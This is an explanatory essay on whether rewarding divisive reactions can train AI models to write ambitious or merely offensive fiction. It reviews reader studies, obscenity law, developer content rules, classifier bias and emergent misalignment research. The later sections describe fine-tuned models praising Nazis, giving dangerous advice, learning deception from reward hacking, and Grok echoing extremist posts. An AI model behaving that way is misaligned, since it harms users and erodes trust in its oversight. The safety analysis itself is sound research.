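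Among participants who knew less about art, judging the challenging portraits raised their average liking from 2.72 to 3.78 on a seven-point scale. Looking without judging barely changed it, from 3.00 to 2.90. Liking for the easy portraits barely changed in either group. In a later experiment with new portraits, liking for the challenging ones rose similarly, from 2.48 to 3.25. So some of the low marks for a story like E might come from readers who haven't yet had a reason to put effort into it.

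Among people who knew more about art, liking for the challenging portraits rose significantly only when they looked without judging, perhaps because they were already used to thinking about paintings. Each of these subgroups had only 12 people. Each session lasted about 45 minutes, so it is unknown how long the changes would have lasted.

All the challenging portraits were by well-known artists. Belke and colleagues didn't include worthless pictures that were equally hard to understand, so they can't tell whether reflection helps people recognise good work or helps them find something to like in anything strange. The students who found random titles profound are a reason to worry about the second. A reward for ratings that rise after reflection could favour stories that only seem to have a hidden meaning.

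### When readers reconsider an AI story

Sathya, Huang and Cheng (2026), in *Evaluation Framework for AI Creativity*, studied reflection with AI fiction. They had Google's Gemini 3 Pro write 12 stories of about 400 words, on three topics and in four tones (surreal, clinical, melancholic and witty). One clinical story describes a computer shutting down, with details of its fans and voltages and no feeling at all. Each of 115 readers read one story, so each story had 8 to 11 readers. They went through the following steps:

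1. They rated how much they enjoyed the story and how creative it was, from 1 to 7.
2. They answered 11 questions about it, such as whether the plot felt fresh, whether they felt empathy with the characters and whether events followed logically.
3. They rated its creativity again.

The clinical stories gained 0.30 points for creativity and the melancholic ones lost 0.21. Sathya and colleagues think that analysing the stories helped readers appreciate technical difficulty and weakened the emotional effect of the sadder ones. That may be right, but the questions could also have caused the change directly. Several asked about logic, topic and tone, which were the clinical stories' strengths, so answering them could have drawn readers' attention to what those stories did well. The shifts are also small. There were about 29 readers for each tone, and if their individual changes typically differed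 by a point, the margin of error would be nearly 0.4, more than either shift.

The readers didn't rate their enjoyment a second time, so the study can't show whether reflection made anyone like a story more. Enjoyment and creativity ratings also depended on different things. Fresh vocabulary accounted for 17.6% of the weight in predicting the second creativity rating, compared with 4.5% for enjoyment. A model trained on such creativity ratings might learn to use unusual words, which is an easy gimmick. The stories also weren't designed to offend, so the results provide little evidence about whether a shocking story would lose its appeal after ten minutes' thought.

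The cost is moderate. The researchers paid each reader £1.25, and half finished within 4.5 minutes. At that price, ten readers for each of 1,000 stories would cost £12,500 before fees. Longer stories would cost more, and a delayed second rating would roughly double the cost.

### What a middling average can hide

Across the 12 stories in the same study, a story's average creativity rating and the standard deviation of its ratings had a correlation of −0.71 before reflection and −0.74 after it. Readers mostly agreed about stories with averages above 5.5 and disagreed much more about those between 3.5 and 5.5. Sathya and colleagues conclude that a score of around 4.5 often reflects polarization rather than mediocrity.

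This partly supports distrust of averages, since a middling mean can hide readers who loved a story. But in this set, the stories that divided readers most usually had lower average creativity ratings, so rewarding variance alone would have pushed the model away from the best-rated stories.

Part of the correlation may come from the scale. On a scale from 1 to 7, the largest possible standard deviation for a story with a mean of μ is

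√((μ − 1)(7 − μ))

which is 2.96 when the mean is 4.5 and 2.24 when it is 6. A story can't get a very high average unless nearly everyone rates it highly, so there is less room to disagree about it.

A wide spread doesn't necessarily mean that readers split into two camps, either. Ratings of 2, 3, 3, 4, 4, 5, 5, 6, 6 and 7 have a mean of 4.5 and a standard deviation of 1.5, but no gap in the middle. Five 2s and five 7s have the same mean and a standard deviation of 2.5. Sathya and colleagues infer polarization from the standard deviation without showing the shape of the ratings, which would be hard to judge anyway with about ten readers per story. Their advice to report the spread alongside the mean is sound. The spread shows a developer which stories readers disagreed about, but not which ones are ambitious.

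### Asking readers why

The obvious way to separate C from E is to ask readers why they disliked them. One reader might say that the story mocked her religion, and another that he couldn't follow it. A developer could then exclude hostility caused by insults while still rewarding disagreement over difficulty. Asking would add perhaps a minute to each reading, and a language model could sort the answers.

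People are often wrong about why they like or dislike something. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes evidence that people often seem to invent the reasons for their tastes afterwards, and that concentrating on reasons can make them worse judges. *The Arbitrariness of Aesthetic Judgment* describes two studies of wine tasters. In one, researchers dyed a white wine red, and tasters described it almost entirely in words for red wine. In the other, tasters who believed a wine was a great one called it "complex" and "balanced", while those who thought the same wine was an ordinary table wine called it "simple" and "unbalanced".

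The philosopher Dominic Lopes, whom the paper discusses, draws the milder conclusion that people can respond to real qualities in a work without being able to put them into words. But a developer would still be collecting readers' explanations. A reader who resents a story's politics may sincerely complain about its prose, and a reader who knows that an AI wrote the story may find it hollow for that reason.

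No published experiment seems to have used readers' stated reasons to separate offensive stories from ambitious ones. If a developer rewarded only certain complaints, the writing model could learn to attract them. It might write an insult so obscurely that offended readers called the story confusing.

### Whether hostile readers finished

Another simple check is whether the people who hated a story read to the end. Someone who stopped at the first swear word can't say what the swearing was for. An app can easily record how far people scroll, although some may scroll to the end without reading.

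Even paid readers may hurry. In the study by Sathya and colleagues, the quickest participant completed everything in 1.7 minutes. If each of the roughly 15 questions took two seconds, that left 72 seconds for a story of about 400 words, or around 340 words a minute. A typical adult reads about 240 words a minute, though a fast reader could manage 340. The researchers reviewed the fast responses and kept them. No published work seems to have tested whether hostile raters of fiction are less likely to have finished the story, or whether finishing it would change their ratings.

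Excluding people who stop early would reward the model for driving hostile readers away on the first page. If all seven of D's hostile readers gave up at the first insult, only its three scores of 10 would remain. D's mean would jump from 3.7 to 10, and its total under a reward of μ + λσ, with λ at 1, would rise from 7.8 to 10, ahead of the ambitious story B at 9.5. Giving an abandoned story the lowest mark avoids this problem, but it penalises slow or difficult fiction, which people also abandon. The safest approach is probably to pay people to finish and treat missing endings as missing data, although this would make a cheap test expensive.

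### How American courts judge offensive art

Courts have faced a similar problem for decades. In *Miller v. California* (1973), the United States Supreme Court considered the conviction of a man who had mailed unrequested advertisements for sexually explicit books. It set out a test for obscenity, a category of sexual material that the constitutional right to free speech doesn't protect. A work is obscene only if it meets all three conditions:

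1. The average person, applying the standards of the community, would find that the work as a whole appeals to an unhealthy interest in sex.
2. It shows or describes sexual conduct, as state law defines it, in a patently offensive way.
3. As a whole, it lacks "serious literary, artistic, political, or scientific value".

The third condition works as a quality exception, because under *Miller* offence counts against a work only when the work also lacks serious value. The law protects a novel that has serious value even if it disgusts most of a town. The quality gates that developers use work differently, because they withhold a reward until a work is good enough.

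In *Pope v. Illinois* (1987), a trial court had told jurors to judge the value of some magazines by the views of ordinary adults in Illinois. The Supreme Court held that this was wrong because a work's value doesn't depend on how much local approval it has won. Jurors should ask whether a reasonable person would find serious value in the work as a whole. Community standards still apply to the first two conditions.

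This is a clear statement of the view held by critics of mean-preference rewards. A reward model that estimates artistic value by averaging a panel's ratings makes much the same mistake as the Illinois court. But a developer can't recruit the "reasonable person" in *Pope* as a rater. Justice Antonin Scalia, who agreed with the result, doubted that reasonable people could settle questions of taste, writing that "there is no use litigating about it". Justice William Brennan had concluded in 1973 that no definition of obscenity was clear enough to give fair warning to people who sold such material to consenting adults.

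Later cases show how unevenly the test can work. In 1990, a federal judge in Florida ruled that an album by the rap group 2 Live Crew was obscene. The group had called experts who testified to the music's value, while the sheriff had offered little evidence beyond the recording. An appeals court reversed the decision in 1992, refusing to assume that a judge could determine the album's artistic value just by listening to it. Also in 1990, a jury in Cincinnati acquitted a museum and its director over an exhibition of Robert Mapplethorpe's photographs, after art experts had defended the pictures. The judge had ruled that each photograph was a whole work, so the jury had to judge the disputed pictures separately from the rest of the exhibition.

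### What the legal test would look like as a reward

A developer could copy the test's structure by subtracting points for offence only when a separate score for artistic value is low. That would treat a dark, serious story better than a flat penalty for offence would. But the test covers only sexual material, so the developer would have to invent equivalents for insults, cruelty and violence.

Judging the whole work also has a drawback, because it can excuse offence that the work doesn't need. In the earlier example, the model added a gratuitous jibe to the ambitious story B. B as a whole still has serious value, so the exception would excuse the jibe. Reinforcement learning usually gives one score to a complete draft, so it would reinforce the jibe along with the rest. A rule applied to each sentence separately would penalise the jibe, but it would also penalise a villain's speech that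 the story needs.

The value score is the hardest part to scale. Courts can spend days hearing experts discuss one album, while training may require scores for hundreds of thousands of drafts. A reward model would have to imitate the experts, and there is little reason to trust existing ones to do this well, given that an image reward model marked down Munch and Matisse.

Courts also have an easier job, because they only have to decide whether the state may punish someone. A great deal of worthless work passes that test. A reward has to rank the drafts that pass, and a story's legality is no reason to train a model to write more like it.

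### What developers' rules say

AI companies have written their own rules about dark material. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company wants its models to behave, aims to give users as much freedom as is safe and feasible. The commentary *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* outlines how the February 2025 version sorted content into three groups:

- Prohibited content means sexual content involving minors. The model must not produce it, even by altering text that a user supplies.
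- Restricted content includes dangerous information and sensitive personal data. The model may transform such material when the user supplies it.
- Sensitive content includes erotica and gore. The model may produce it in suitable contexts, and may also transform it.

OpenAI has since revised the document. *Model Release Notes* (2026) describes an August 18 update on teenagers, false premises and honesty about capabilities, among other things. None of the listed changes mentions creative writing.

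Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, relies more on judgment. It says that fiction, poetry and art can have great value and may explore subjects such as sexual abuse, crime or torture from complex perspectives. It asks the model to weigh that value against the chance that somebody is using a story as a shield, for example to get instructions for a crime. It also counts needless refusal to engage with fiction as a fault.

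OpenAI's groups are based first on the kind of content and then on the context, which makes them easier to check. Anthropic's approach leaves more room for an unusual work, but two graders could apply it to the same story and disagree. Both companies allow dark themes and are mainly concerned with harm and misuse. A tasteless but harmless joke and a great satire could both be acceptable under either approach. Neither approach offers a way to tell whether a cruel scene improves a story.

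Written rules are the easiest of these tests to use, because a language model can check every draft against them. The main difficulty in training is that the rules depend partly on who is asking and why, while a training prompt may be a single line with no real person behind it. The rules can limit what a variance reward encourages, but the developer still needs another measure to choose among the drafts they allow.

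### Mistakes by automatic classifiers

The fastest test is a toxicity classifier. It costs almost nothing per draft, so a developer could subtract its score from every reward. But these classifiers are trained on people's labels and often flag words regardless of who is speaking.

Dialect is the best-documented example of language mistaken for offence. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (2019), Maarten Sap and colleagues found that classifiers were up to twice as likely to label a tweet offensive if it was in African American English. Some of the bias came from the human labels. Annotators were less likely to call a tweet offensive when they were told its likely dialect. A fiction model trained against such a classifier could learn to avoid writing characters who speak African American English.

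Mock insults cause similar mistakes. *Fighting Hate Speech, Silencing Drag Queens?* (2021), by Thiago Dias Oliva and colleagues, used Google's Perspective classifier to score Twitter posts by drag performers and other public figures. Perspective rated many of the performers' accounts as more toxic than those of white nationalists. Drag performers often use rude words affectionately, and a white nationalist can express contempt politely. The comedians described the same problem with context when they complained about moderation.

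Both studies concern tweets, so they don't show how often a classifier would misjudge a short story. But a classifier could easily misjudge fiction, since a novel against racism may quote racists at length.

Even a fairly accurate classifier might leave more offensive stories than ambitious ones. Suppose, as in an earlier example, that a model writes an offensive story once in 50 drafts and an ambitious one once in 1,000. Among 10,000 drafts there would be 200 offensive stories and 10 ambitious ones. If a classifier caught 90% of the offensive stories and wrongly removed 20% of the ambitious ones, 20 offensive and 8 ambitious stories would remain. That is a large improvement on the original ratio of 20 to 1, but the remaining offensive stories would be the ones the classifier couldn't recognise, and a variance reward would teach the model to write more of them.

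## Does training on provocation change a model's other behaviour?

Developers usually use one model for many jobs, so the chatbot that writes a horror story may also answer questions about medicines or debts. If a variance reward changed only the fiction, the worst result would be some bad stories, but it would do much more harm if it also made the model's other answers provocative.

There is some reason to expect that training a model to provoke would change its other behaviour. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o (trained it further on a small set of examples) to write insecure code without warning the user. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. This effect, in which fine-tuning on narrow data causes broad bad behaviour,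 is called emergent misalignment.

### Training on unpopular tastes

Insecure code can harm the person who asked for it, which is not true of most provocative fiction. Woodruff (2025), in *Aesthetic Preferences Can Cause Emergent Misalignment*, used data that harmed nobody. Models that were already misaligned, after training on medical disinformation, lies or reward hacking, tended to express tastes that most people don't share. Woodruff tested whether the connection also worked in the other direction:

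1. Woodruff chose some unpopular preferences in art, music, colour, architecture and atmosphere, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 suggested more.
2. Claude turned them into short exchanges. Asked what music it likes, the assistant might name out-of-tune recorder solos. In another exchange, it praises Soviet-era housing blocks.
3. Woodruff fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on these exchanges.
4. The fine-tuned model answered the open-ended questions from the insecure-code study, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, and another language model judged the answers.

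On average, 15.9% of the answers were misaligned. Woodruff then varied the data to find out why. Training on popular tastes, expressed in the same settings and with the same force, had a much smaller effect. Unpopular tastes still caused misalignment when the assistant expressed them mildly and explained them at length, so the cause was neither the strength of the opinions nor simply having them. The pattern also appeared in Qwen2.5-32B, an open model. *Inoculation Prompting* (Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, 2025) later reported that the same data also misaligned GPT-4.1-mini. The effect was smaller in both of these models than in GPT-4.1.

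The result is worrying for a variance reward, but an unpopular taste isn't necessarily a divisive one. If almost everybody dislikes recorder solos, ratings of them vary little. The assistant was also giving opinions as its own, whereas a story can contain opinions that belong only to a character.

### Training on swearing

*Profanity causes emergent misalignment, but with qualitatively different results than insecure code* describes a separate experiment that changed the style of a model's answers but aimed to keep their content the same. The researcher had a language model add frequent swearing to helpful answers about Wikipedia topics. Two models then screened out rewrites that insulted the reader or changed the facts, which left about 2,000. The researcher fine-tuned one copy of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on these rewrites and another on polite answers.

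The first copy became generally ruder. It told a bored user to stop being feeble and explain the problem. In the role of world ruler, it proposed a global minimum wage and a ban on most fossil fuels. The researcher read the 75 answers that an automatic judge had rated worst and found only ten clearly malicious, compared with none from the polite copy. In one of the more disturbing answers, the first copy asked the user to track down a woman who it said had left it.

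The insecure-code models often sounded like cartoon villains, while this one sounded like an unpleasant person who swears a lot. If training on provocative fiction had this milder effect, the model's replies might become tiresome and sometimes nasty, without any talk of ruling the world.

### The character behind the text

These differences fit the leading explanation, which is that the model infers what sort of character would write its training examples and then behaves more like that character everywhere. The main evidence comes from *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025), an OpenAI paper presented at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2026. Models learn to imitate many kinds of speaker from their original training text. If a malicious speaker would be likely to write the new examples, the model can easily predict them by imitating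 that speaker more, and it then picks up the speaker's other habits too.

Wang and colleagues looked for such characters inside GPT-4o. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into features, some of which correspond to recognisable ideas such as sarcasm. From 2.1 million features, they picked 1,000 that had become more active after fine-tuning on bad advice or insecure code. They strengthened each one in the original model and kept the ten that most reliably made it misbehave.

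The most powerful feature was called the "toxic persona" because it was most active on quotations from morally dubious characters. Strengthening it made an ordinary GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it improved the behaviour of misaligned versions. Six of the ten features had some connection with sarcasm, including one for scathing reviews, and several were connected with fiction, so biting satire might activate some of the same features. Models can already write satire without becoming malicious, so the danger would be training that made those features more active outside fiction. Nobody seems to have measured whether training on creative writing does this.

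*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) supports the explanation with a different intervention. Removing a set of persona-related directions from a model's activity throughout fine-tuning cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, and adding them to a model that had no such fine-tuning raised the rate to as much as 45.4%. The misaligned persona is not always consistent, however. Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, found that some models gave harmful answers while still describing themselves as aligned. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) proposes that harmful training also weakens a model's ability to keep different characters distinct, which would be a serious fault in a model that writes fiction.

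In a plain-language summary of its work, OpenAI suggests asking what sort of person would excel at the training task, and how that person would act in other situations. Both a daring novelist and an internet troll would do well under a reward for divided reactions. If a model's early drafts contain more insults than ambitious stories, training is more likely to teach it to act like the troll.

### How much the experiments show

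Fine-tuning on material other than unpopular tastes and swearing may have similar effects. In *Will Any Crap Cause Emergent Misalignment?*, Bostock (2025) fine-tuned the small model GPT-4.1-nano on 200 harmless answers with a scatological theme, such as "Dog poo" for something you might find on a pavement. The model then occasionally gave harmful answers, including advice to mix household cleaning products, and did so more often than a copy trained on ordinary answers to the same questions. Owain Evans, a co-author of the insecure-code study, replied that even fine-tuning on benign data can produce 1% to 2% misaligned answers.

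Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, repeated both experiments on Llama 3.1. They found misalignment in 5.88% of coherent answers after training on unpopular tastes and 4.52% after training on scatological data. They treat these rates as a baseline for the effect of odd but harmless data, and say researchers should account for it before attributing misalignment to a particular mechanism.

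A little evidence suggests that oddness alone doesn't cause the problem. If it did, ambitious fiction would be as risky as insults. A reader of Bostock's post rewrote the scatological answers in mystical language, so that excrement on the pavement became "the same awareness that appears as the walker". The model initially predicted these answers no better than the crude ones, with an error of about 7 compared with 6, but it misbehaved less after training on them. This was one informal run, so it only hints that strange writing is safer than crude writing.

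The judge models that score alignment are another weakness. In the profanity experiment, the original judge gave a harmless, enthusiastic but foul-mouthed description of the Svalbard seed vault 10 out of 100 for alignment. The researcher switched to another judge and told it to ignore swearing, which reduced the bias but didn't remove it. Gupta and colleagues scored the same set of answers using different judge models, cut-offs and ways of combining scores, and the share judged misaligned ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%.

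A reader of Woodruff's post asked whether the model had learned to say evil things or merely unpopular ones. Testing it on harmless opinions that most people reject would help answer this. Another reader suggested having the assistant admit its odd tastes with embarrassment, because a person who does that seems eccentric, while one who smirks seems to want a reaction. Either test would be useful for studying a variance reward, which might make a model eccentric or teach it to provoke.

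### From fixed examples to rewards

All the experiments on tastes, swearing and scatology trained models to imitate fixed examples, whereas a variance reward would score the model's own drafts. Wang and colleagues tested something closer to this by using reinforcement learning on OpenAI's o3-mini, a model that reasons before it answers. A grader rewarded insecure code or inaccurate advice about health, law or car maintenance, and the model became misaligned on unrelated questions. In its reasoning, it sometimes mentioned playing another character, such as an "edgy persona". The misalignment was stronger in a version without safety training.

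A reward can therefore cause emergent misalignment without any examples to copy. But this reward favoured answers that could hurt the user, which teaches bad behaviour more directly than rewarding stories that some readers dislike. Wang and colleagues found that a model that had learned to cheat on real coding tasks became more deceptive but not broadly misaligned. El and Zou rewarded models for winning over simulated audiences, but they checked only the kinds of text they had trained the models to write.

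The form of the training text may matter too. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) found that training on human-written documents did not reliably cause misalignment, while training on artificial questions and answers based on the same content did. A story resembles a document in that a cruel narrator is not the assistant giving its own views, so training on fiction might be safer than training on statements of taste. However, a chatbot writes stories in reply to requests, in the same format as its advice.

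A developer would also train the model on plenty of ordinary material, which reduces the problem but can hide what remains. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, a fifth of which were for fish dishes with poisonous ingredients. The model gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when a bored user mentioned being on a fishing trip. A fiction model could likewise pass the usual tests but give misaligned answers when a question resembled a request for a story.

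Later training has the same limitation. Wang and colleagues almost eliminated misalignment on their tests with about 120 examples of secure code. But Dubiński and colleagues found that a model could still misbehave when a prompt looked like a coding task, even after training on 10,000 helpful and harmless answers.

### Asking for the bad trait openly

Developers can use inoculation prompting to try to stop an unwanted behaviour from spreading beyond the training task. They add an instruction that requests the behaviour, such as "You are a malicious, evil assistant", to the training examples, then remove it before anyone uses the model. Because the instruction already accounts for the bad behaviour, training is less likely to change the model's default character.

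Tan and colleagues tried that instruction with the unpopular tastes. The model gave far fewer misaligned answers but kept much of its unpopular taste on a test with choices such as *Sharknado* or *The Godfather*. A developer of unusual fiction would want something close to this result.

In another paper called *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) tested the method on hostile writing. They took replies from Change My View, a Reddit forum where people invite others to argue with them, and kept those that were both persuasive and toxic. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on 24,000 posts and replies. In some versions, the training prompts included a request for a mean or harassing reply.

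Four of the five requests reduced harassment in the model's later replies, compared with training normally and only asking for politeness afterwards. "Write a very mean and disrespectful response" worked better than milder wording, while a request for a reply that would trigger a moderation system did not work. An AI judge also rated the replies slightly more persuasive when the successful requests were used, though it may have scored them higher because they were politer.

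Wichers and colleagues offer an approximate formula for why stronger requests help:

change in ordinary behaviour = k × (level of the trait that training aims for − level that the request already produces)

Here k is the share of the training effect that remains without the request, and it was usually close to 1 in the tests. Suppose a model's ordinary stories score 10 out of 100 for offensiveness, the training stories score 60, and k is 0.8. If the request alone raises the model's score to 50, training adds the other 10 points. Eight of those remain without the request, so the model's ordinary stories then score 18. If a milder request raises the score only to 20, training adds 40 points, 32 of them remain, and the ordinary stories score 42.

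A variance reward might undo this protection because it has no fixed target for offensiveness. GRPO would keep favouring the more divisive drafts in each group even after the model was meeting the request. If training pushed the requested stories from 50 to 90, the ordinary ones would again rise by 32 points. Wichers and colleagues also saw early signs that inoculation works less well with longer training on toxic replies.

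### Whether a request for dark fiction would protect the model

A developer could make every training prompt ask clearly for transgressive fiction, which would give the cruelty in the model's drafts an innocent explanation. The original insecure-code study provides some support for this approach. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) notes that the broad misalignment did not appear when the training prompts asked for insecure code for educational purposes.

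But Dubiński and colleagues later found misalignment in GPT-4.1 after the same educational training, provided that the test questions contained cues from the training prompts. This is a problem for fiction because customers will keep asking for dark stories even after a developer removes an instruction to be evil, and each request could bring back the character the model learned in training. An offensive story might be what the customer wanted, but the models in these experiments did worse things than anything in their training examples.

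Innocent prompts could also trigger the behaviour if they were worded like the inoculation prompt, even when they meant the opposite. By analogy, a model trained on requests for disturbing stories might write one when asked for a gentle bedtime story. Training on a model's own answers, which is closer to reinforcement learning, reduced this effect but didn't eliminate it. Inoculation isn't limited to training that copies examples, since Anthropic has used it in reinforcement learning for its production models, though against cheating on tasks rather than offensive fiction.

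Asking for provocation during training could also suppress qualities the developer wants. Wichers and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 mini on answers that were both empathetic and playful, and asked for playfulness during training so that the model wouldn't become playful by default. This worked, but the model also failed to learn empathy, probably because playful answers tend to be empathetic. When the training answers were playful and brief, asking for brevity barely reduced the model's playfulness. If a model's ambitious drafts also tend to be provocative, asking for provocation could make its ordinary stories less ambitious. Asking specifically for gratuitous insults might avoid that, though no published experiment seems to have tried either request with fiction.

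### Grok's instructions in July 2025

An instruction to risk offence can make a model behave badly without any new training. In early July 2025, the published instructions for Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, told it not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. On July 8, Grok praised Hitler in public replies on X and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI removed the line about political incorrectness the same day.

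In its July 12 apology, xAI blamed other instructions. It said a software update, live for about 16 hours, had brought back old lines telling Grok that it was not afraid to offend politically correct people and that it should reflect the tone of the post it was answering and be engaging. xAI said these lines led Grok to put engaging the user ahead of its values and to echo extremist posts, and that the fault was independent of the underlying language model.

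On that account, xAI had changed Grok's instructions and not a reward, so the episode isn't a case of emergent misalignment. It shows why a developer who uses inoculation has to remove the instruction before release. It also suggests that a model told to be blunt and engaging may go far beyond bluntness, but Grok was also told to match other people's tone, so it's hard to say how much the permission to offend contributed.

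Requests from users can have a milder version of the same effect. For *@GROKSET*, Migliarini, Ercevik and colleagues (2026) collected about 1.1 million posts from conversations involving Grok between March and October 2025. An automatic classifier flagged 366 of Grok's replies (0.09%) as toxic. Most of these came when users asked Grok to play a character or when it copied their hostile tone. One user, for example, asked for a translation of a post about deadly floods in the style of the rapper Snoop Dogg, with swearing. The collection probably missed the worst replies, because the classifier found no attacks on people's identity even though the period included July 8. The researchers had sampled less heavily in July, and they warn that moderators may have deleted the most serious cases before the posts were collected.
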